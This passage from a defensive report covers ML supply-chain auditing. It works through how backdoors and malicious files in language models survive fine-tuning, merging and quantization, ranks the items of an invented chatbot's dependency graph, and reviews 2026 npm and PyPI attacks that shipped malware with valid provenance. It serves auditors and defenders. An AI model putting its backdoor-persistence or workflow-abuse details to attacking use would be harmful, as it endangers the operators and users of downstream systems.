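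For `lab/base`, the auditor should therefore ask the lab whether the model and its teacher share a base, and whether `lab/base` learned from the teacher's text alone or from its probabilities. The lab can answer both questions without publishing any data. These experiments mostly test students straight after training, so they provide little evidence about whether a trait would survive later changes to the student. Until someone measures that, the auditor can treat the trait like an ordinary backdoor in the weights.

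### Matching faults to arrows

How derivatives are made can matter more than how many there are. In a family like the Granite one described earlier, the base model has 13 quantized copies and five fine-tunes as children. If a backdoor survives quantization with probability 0.9 and fine-tuning with probability 0.2, the expected number of affected children is 12.7. If all 18 children were fine-tunes, it would be 3.6.

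The entries below are starting assumptions for an auditor who hasn't yet tested the derivative. "Output" means training a new model on text or probabilities generated by the faulty model.

| Fault | Fine-tuning | Merging | Quantization | Re-saving | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a pickle file | Rarely passes, but can infect the developer's machine | As for fine-tuning | As for fine-tuning | Rarely passes; always does if someone copies the file unopened | Doesn't pass |
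| Malicious Python file or chat template | Passes if the developer keeps it | Depends on whose files the developer keeps | Template usually passes | Passes if copied | Doesn't pass |
| Unsafe format | Often passes | Depends on the tool | GGUF removes it | Safetensors removes it | Doesn't pass |
| Ordinary backdoor in the weights | Usually weaker, sometimes gone | Usually gone | Usually passes | Always passes | Rarely passes through text, often through probabilities |
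| Backdoor built to survive that step | Often passes | Nearly always passes | Can pass | Always passes | Can pass |
| Dormant fault built for that step | Can appear | Can appear | Can appear | Stays dormant | Unknown |
| Trait learned from generated data | Unknown; assume weaker | Unknown | Unknown; assume it passes | Always passes | Can be strong with a shared base, otherwise weak or absent |

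## A worked audit and the choice of controls

Most real systems combine several kinds of arrow, so an auditor has to look for both stolen accounts and inherited faults in the same graph. The invented chatbot below has ten upstream items, few enough to audit by hand. It answers questions with Q, a quantized language model. It finds relevant documents with E, an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers that a program can compare.

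| Item | What it is | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| B | Base language model | A research lab |
| F1 | Fine-tune of B | Nia |
| F2 | Another fine-tune of B | Omar |
| M | Merge of F1 and F2 | Nia |
| C | Conversion script | The runtime team |
| Q | Quantized copy of M, made with C | Pia |
| E | Embedding model | A university |
| R | Remote code for E, in its own repository | Raj |
| L | Runtime that loads both models | The runtime team |
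| T | Package that L needs | Tess |

Eight parties control the ten items, counting the lab, the university and the runtime team as one party each, although each may have many accounts. The count excludes the hub and the package registry that deliver the files.

### Who can change the chatbot

The operator has pinned nothing. The chatbot loads Q and E and runs L, while E brings in R and L brings in T. These five arrows are live. The other six show how Q was made. F1 and F2 are fine-tunes of B, Nia merged them into M, and Pia used C to convert M into Q.

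npm's measures ignore these labels, so by their definitions the chatbot implicitly trusts ten items and eight maintainers. The script below follows only *loads* and *runs* arrows. It counts a party if one of that party's items arrives through an unpinned arrow.

```python
arrows = [
    ("bot", "Q", "loads"), ("bot", "E", "loads"), ("bot", "L", "runs"),
    ("E", "R", "runs"), ("L", "T", "runs"),
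    ("Q", "M", "derived from"), ("Q", "C", "converted by"),
    ("M", "F1", "derived from"), ("M", "F2", "derived from"),
    ("F1", "B", "derived from"), ("F2", "B", "derived from"),
]
owner = {"B": "lab", "F1": "Nia", "F2": "Omar", "M": "Nia",
         "C": "runtime team", "Q": "Pia", "E": "university",
         "R": "Raj", "L": "runtime team", "T": "Tess"}

def live_parties(pinned=()):
    seen, live, queue = {"bot"}, set(), ["bot"]
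    while queue:
        item = queue.pop()
        for user, needed, label in arrows:
            if user == item and label in ("loads", "runs"):
                if needed not in pinned:
                    live.add(owner[needed])
                if needed not in seen:
                    seen.add(needed)
                    queue.append(needed)
    return live

print(live_parties())       # five parties
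print(live_parties({"L"}))  # four: pinning L doesn't pin T
```

The five are Pia, the university, Raj, the runtime team and Tess. If each party had a 1% chance of having its account stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 4.9% for these five and 7.7% for all eight.

New uploads from the lab, Nia or Omar can't reach the chatbot unless Pia makes another copy of M. The auditor should ask Pia whether a program makes these copies automatically, because Nia's next upload would then reach the chatbot without anybody deciding to convert it.

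Counting the items each party controls would give a misleading picture of risk. Nia controls two of the ten items, as many as the runtime team, but someone who stole her password couldn't change what the chatbot runs tonight, while someone who stole Raj's could run any code on its server.

### Converting M instead of loading Q

The operator may decide to stop relying on Pia and convert M in-house. If the deployment script downloads the current version of M each time, this only replaces one live party with another:

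| Choice | Parties who can change what runs next |
|---|---|
| Load Q, unpinned | Pia, the university, Raj, the runtime team, Tess |
| Convert the current M at every deployment | Nia, the university, Raj, the runtime team, Tess |
| Convert M from a pinned commit | The university, Raj, the runtime team, Tess |

The change gives Nia live control. C may become live too if the script also downloads the latest converter, but that would not add another party, because the same team publishes L.

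Pinning Q would also have brought the total down to four, but a pinned Q still contains anything Pia changed when she made it, such as the chat template or the rounding of the weights. Converting M from a pinned commit keeps out those changes as well as any she makes later. The operator then has to carry out the conversion checks described earlier.

### The same audit without a parent tag

Suppose Pia never filled in the `base_model` tag on Q, and the file doesn't name the tool that made it. A graph built from declared links then stops at Q and omits M, F1, F2, B and C, so the chatbot appears to depend on five items and five parties instead of ten and eight. An auditor who used the npm counts as a risk score would wrongly rate the system as safer because Pia left the tag blank.

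The number of live parties is still five, because every live arrow comes from the operator's own code, the files it loads or the package lists. Missing tags affect only the search for inherited faults. If Omar announces next month that he trained F2 on poisoned data, the auditor won't find F2 in the inventory and won't know that the warning applies. The operator also can't convert M unless it knows that M is the model to convert.

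Comparing weights can recover part of this history. A list of common base models may well include B but is unlikely to include M. If the candidates include F1 and F2 but not M, the auditor may wrongly attribute Nia's merge to Pia. The auditor could record "B, inferred from weights; steps between B and Q unknown" and ask Pia for the missing steps.

### Ranking the ten items

A reasonable rule is for the auditor to check live items before past ones, since a clean test of a live item may be out of date after the next download. Within each group, the most dangerous items come first. New Zealand's NCSC, in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, likewise separates components by whether an exploit could expose training data, degrade the system or run malicious code. If two items are equally dangerous, the auditor starts with the one that is easier to check.

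| Rank | Item | Live | Fault to look for | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | Yes | Any malicious code | Read a few Python files |
| 2 | E | Yes | A configuration that names other remote code; altered weights | Read the configuration, then compare search results |
| 3 | T | Yes | Any malicious code | Compare each release with the last |
| 4 | L | Yes | Any malicious code; loader flaws | Too large to read in full; check advisories and publishers |
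| 5 | Q | Yes | Altered weights or chat template | Rebuild it from M |
| 6 | C | No | Conversion errors | Rebuilding Q covers this if the auditor tests the result against M |
| 7 | M | No | Backdoor | Repeat the merge, then test Q |
| 8 | B | No | Backdoor | Test B and Q |
| 9 | F1, F2 | No | Backdoor | Test each model; nobody can repeat the training exactly |

E ranks above the two packages because the operator has agreed to run remote code for this model, and E's configuration file specifies which repository that code comes from. The university could therefore bypass Raj by pointing the loader to its own files.

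B ranks above F1 and F2 even though it is further from the chatbot. If Nia gave the two fine-tunes equal shares, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes that each made to B's weights, then

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}F_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}F_2 = B + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_2.$$

A backdoor that Omar trained into F2 is part of $\Delta_2$, so merging halves the weight changes behind it. A backdoor in B is part of the first term, which the merge keeps at full strength. The merge also halves whatever each fine-tune did to weaken that backdoor. If F1 and F2 had suppressed it in different ways, the arithmetic suggests that it could partly return in M, so finding no backdoor in either fine-tune wouldn't show that M is free of one.

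M is easier to check than the models it came from because merging is ordinary arithmetic. An auditor who has F1, F2 and Nia's recipe can recompute M and compare the result with the original file.

### What each control removes

Seven controls are in common use or under discussion. Applied to all the chatbot's live items, they have very different effects on the number of parties who can change it:

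| Control | Live parties left | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning | 0 | Updates that the operator hasn't chosen |
| Private mirror with fixed copies | 0 | The same updates, and reliance on the hub and registry |
| Safe formats | 5 | Code inside weight files |
| Scanning | 5 | Some malicious files |
| Signing | 5 | Files that the publisher never signed |
| Provenance records | 5 | Releases built somewhere unexpected |
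| AI bill of materials | 5 | Nothing directly; it records what is there |

Only the first two controls remove live arrows. The others give the operator better evidence about an item or make a particular attack harder. Most of these help only if the operator rejects files that fail the check.

### Pinning and its cost

To bring the count to zero, the operator pins Q, E and R to exact commits and fixes L and T with a lock file that contains hashes. R needs its own pin because it is in a different repository from E. The package installers and Hugging Face's libraries already support this, so the operator doesn't have to wait for a new standard.

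Pinning delays fixes as well as attacks. An operator who updates L and T once a month waits an average of 15 days for a fix. Many projects wait much longer. Zimmermann and colleagues cite a study of npm in which more than half of the packages that depended on vulnerable code were still affected after a fix came out.

A short delay provides much of the protection with fewer drawbacks. Since July 2026, GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, has waited until a release is at least three days old before proposing it. Security updates are exempt. The malicious keyv release was the latest version for only about 100 minutes, so Dependabot would never have proposed it to projects that relied on the tool for updates.

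The exemption for security updates works only after somebody has published a warning. For the `transformers` flaw described earlier, the warning came three months after the fix.

A three-day wait may also be too short for models. Hugging Face took up to three days to disable the GGUF repositories with malicious chat templates, so an operator who waited exactly that long would only just have avoided the attack.

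For the chatbot, it makes sense to treat code and weights differently. L and T handle untrusted files and receive security fixes, so the operator should review them often but delay routine releases by a few days. Q and E rarely need urgent changes, and each new version must be tested again, so they can stay pinned for longer. R is code, but short enough for someone to read every change.

A private mirror, which is a copy of the files on the operator's own storage, also protects against a deleted repository, a stranger who registers an abandoned name, and a hub that serves altered files after the copy was made. A mirror that synchronizes with the hub every night loses most of this protection because it also copies new malicious releases. Local copies can also bypass checks that a library makes only when it downloads a model, as happened with `diffusers`.

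### Safe formats and scanning

Requiring safetensors for E would remove one way for the university's account to run code, but R would still run. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* reports that Hugging Face has offered the format to the PyTorch Foundation, and describes safetensors as guaranteeing "no remote code execution". That claim is reasonable for the weight file alone, but not for everything that runs when E loads.

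The five live items are still worth scanning, despite the missed attacks and false alarms described earlier, because scanning takes little effort and catches known attacks. A clean result shouldn't move an item down the ranking.

### What a signature proves

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim gives a model's hash. A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim states something else about it, such as a test score. The signature shows who made the claim, and the reader has to decide whether to believe the signer.

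Signing a model takes more steps than signing one file:

1. The publisher hashes every file in the model, or each part of a very large file.
2. A program lists the hashes in a manifest with a standard layout.
3. The publisher signs the manifest.
4. The user checks the signature and the signer's identity, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list.

The user can limit the check to the files they need, which helps when a repository offers the same weights in several formats. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking right after the download and again just before loading.

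Signing prevents anyone from altering a model on the hub unnoticed. But the hub could still serve an old, properly signed version, so users should also check that they received the expected version.

Nia's signature on M doesn't cover Q, because quantization changes the file. Pia has to sign Q, and her signature shows only that Q came from her. The Coalition for Secure AI wants everyone who fine-tunes, distils or quantizes a model to sign the result, which would give the auditor a chain of signed statements from B to Q. One missing signature would break the chain, just as a missing tag breaks a model's family tree.

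A signature added when training ends also proves more than one added at upload, because an insider could alter the model in between. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) similarly complains that nothing on model hubs shows that an uploaded model matches what its developers meant to train.

OpenSSF's experiment with Kaggle, Google's model hub, uses a prototype that signs models automatically when authors upload them with their usual tools. Many more authors will probably sign their models if they don't have to do anything extra. But a thief who can upload through an author's account may get a valid signature on a malicious model. A separate signing key, kept off the machine that does the uploading, would give better protection.

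NVIDIA is furthest along in adopting model signing. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, using the OpenSSF Model Signing specification. When the Coalition for Secure AI approved its paper in September 2025, the software for that specification could sign a model's files, but support for signed provenance was still planned.

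### The 2026 attacks with valid provenance

npm packages have had signed provenance for longer, and attackers spent much of 2026 showing its limits. In May they compromised 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and published 84 malicious versions in two batches six minutes apart. Security Boulevard (2026) calls it the first documented worm to ship packages with valid, signed provenance. By the end of the day the same group had compromised over 170 packages on npm and PyPI, including some from the AI companies Mistral AI and Guardrails AI.

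On 1 June attackers used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to add commits that bypassed code review. Red Hat's release system then built at least 32 malicious packages. Unit 42 points out that the packages' certificates were accurate, since that system had built them.

The attack on OpenAPI React Query Codegen, a code generator with over 150,000 weekly downloads, needed no stolen account at all. Sharma (2026), in *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow*, describes how it worked on 28 August:

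1. An outsider opened a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project's code.
2. The outsider posted the comment "npm publish" on it.
3. The project's release workflow reacted to that comment without checking who had written it.
4. The workflow downloaded the outsider's code, installed its dependencies and published the result through npm's trusted publishing.

The attacker published ten malicious versions, and Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that all ten had valid provenance. A count of npm maintainers would have greatly understated how many people could publish the package, because anyone with a GitHub account could do so.

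Eight of the ten were new patch releases, two for each of four version lines, so ordinary caret ranges would have accepted them. The size of the release did reveal the attack, since version 0.5.4 was about 5.7 MB, 136 times the size of version 0.5.3. Comparing each release of T with the one before it, as in the ranking above, would catch such a change.

Turning off install scripts might not have stopped the attack. Benamou (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Trinitite Hits @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen*, explains that the attacker hid the same command in `binding.gyp`, a settings file for compiling native code, and the compiling tool could run it even with scripts disabled. Benamou also warns victims to isolate an infected machine before revoking its GitHub tokens, because the malware checks for revoked tokens and can delete the user's files if it finds one.

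Less than two weeks later, someone took over the release process of dforge-mcp, a package that connects AI models to outside tools. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) summarizes an investigation by the security company CloudSEK. The attacker could already change the project's main branch, probably because a developer's machine was infected. They edited the release workflow to run after every change, and 14 minutes later they edited it again to publish without a person's approval.

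The malicious version, 0.2.21, contained a previously unknown program called GHAPPIER, which led to remote control of the machine. Version 0.2.21 was the latest release for 35 minutes and 38 seconds. GHAPPIER ran when someone started the package, so npm's new restrictions on install scripts wouldn't have stopped it. The version's provenance record correctly identifies the attacker's commit. In CloudSEK's words, provenance shows where a package was built, "not whether its source was honest".

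CloudSEK advises treating any lock file that pins version 0.2.21 as a sign of possible infection. This shows another drawback of pinning, since a lock file created during the attack keeps pointing to the malicious version. When CloudSEK reported the case 11 days later, neither OSV nor GitHub's database had an advisory, so a tool that checked installed versions against those databases would have missed it.

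Given these cases, the auditor can check who can trigger the workflow that built T and whose code it runs. T's provenance record names that workflow and its repository, so the auditor can read it. Any weakness may already be public. Microsoft found that someone had demonstrated a flaw in AsyncAPI's workflow in April 2026, and that a proposed fix was still under review when attackers attacked in July.

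GitHub changed a default setting in June to stop workflows from downloading outsiders' code in several commonly exploited situations. The OpenAPI React Query Codegen workflow still downloaded outsiders' code in August, so the change didn't protect every project. npm's optional staged publishing would have protected the project better, because a maintainer would have had to approve each release before it was published.

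Trusted publishing has also had a flaw. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports that a problem with slugs, the short names used in web addresses, exposed more than 1,500 packages with 10 million downloads. Provenance still helps against a thief who has only a stolen npm token and publishes from another machine. The operator should reject a release of T that suddenly lacks its usual provenance record, but should not treat a valid record as proof that the code is safe.

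### Vetting people or code

Someone could vet the maintainers, or read the code before users install it. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated how far each approach would go in the npm of 2018. They started with the most influential maintainers or packages and stopped counting each one as a risk once someone had vetted it:

| Vetted | Effect on the average package |
|---|---|
| About 140 maintainers | Half as many unvetted maintainers to trust |
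| About 600 maintainers | Fewer than five left |
| About 300 packages | Half as many unvetted packages to trust |
| 1,500 packages | One tenth as many |
| 4,000 packages | One twenty-fifth as many |

The 140 maintainers were 0.07% of all accounts, so concentration helps defenders as well as attackers. Vetting them was meant to include confirming their identities, teaching them basic security and making sure they used two-factor authentication.

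This halves the number of unvetted accounts that an average package trusts, from about 40 to 20, but the claim that it halves the risk needs qualification. If each of those accounts had an independent 1% chance of theft in a year, and nobody could steal a vetted maintainer's account, the chance of at least one theft would fall from 33% to 18%. But attackers can get past even a well-trained maintainer through phishing, infected laptops and badly written workflows. The last two caused attacks in 2026 that no identity check would have prevented.

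Vetting code takes continual work. If each of the 400 most popular packages had one new release, reviewers would have to read over 100,000 changed lines, about 250 per package. Zimmermann and colleagues suggested using automated analysis or volunteers. npm's malware scan is a small step toward automated analysis, but it checks for attacks and doesn't certify that a release is sound.

The chatbot's operator has only five live parties to vet, and can ask each one how it protects its accounts and who approves its releases. The operator can check R, T, L and C by reading their code, but has to test the other six items because they are weights.

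### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of a program's components. *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, quotes the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, as saying in 2023 that SBOMs should cover AI models and their dependencies. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a minimum set of SBOM fields for AI systems, in seven groups that cover the SBOM itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

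An entry for Q might include:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model identifier | Pia's repository and the exact commit |
| Model producer | Pia, with Nia, Omar and the lab for earlier steps |
| Model hash value | Hash of the GGUF file |
| Model description | Four-bit copy of M, which merges F1 and F2 |
| Dependency relationship | Derived from M |

The last field can record either that one component includes another or that it largely derives from another. This is close to the distinction between a live dependency and a fixed derivation, but not the same, because the chatbot includes Q whether or not the operator has pinned it. No field records who can replace Q, whether the chatbot would accept the replacement, or what evidence supports the claim that Q came from M.

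A bill of materials for an unpinned system also goes out of date at the next download. The hash still identifies the file that was present when someone made the list, so an operator can later check whether the chatbot ever ran a file that researchers have since found to be malicious.

The G7 fields are voluntary, and the working group says an SBOM isn't sufficient on its own and has to feed into tools such as vulnerability scanners. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects the document to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

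*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which CISA and its partners published in July 2026, applies to all software, including AI. It adds component hashes and tells authors to mark missing information as unknown, which would have exposed the gap left by Pia's blank tag. It creates no legal duty either, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

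An auditor can use the G7 fields for the inventory and add four columns: the accounts that can change each item, whether the operator has pinned it, the evidence for its parent, and the date of the last check. In the chatbot's first audit, the pinning column would be "no" for Q, E, R, L and T, and those are the entries to fix first.
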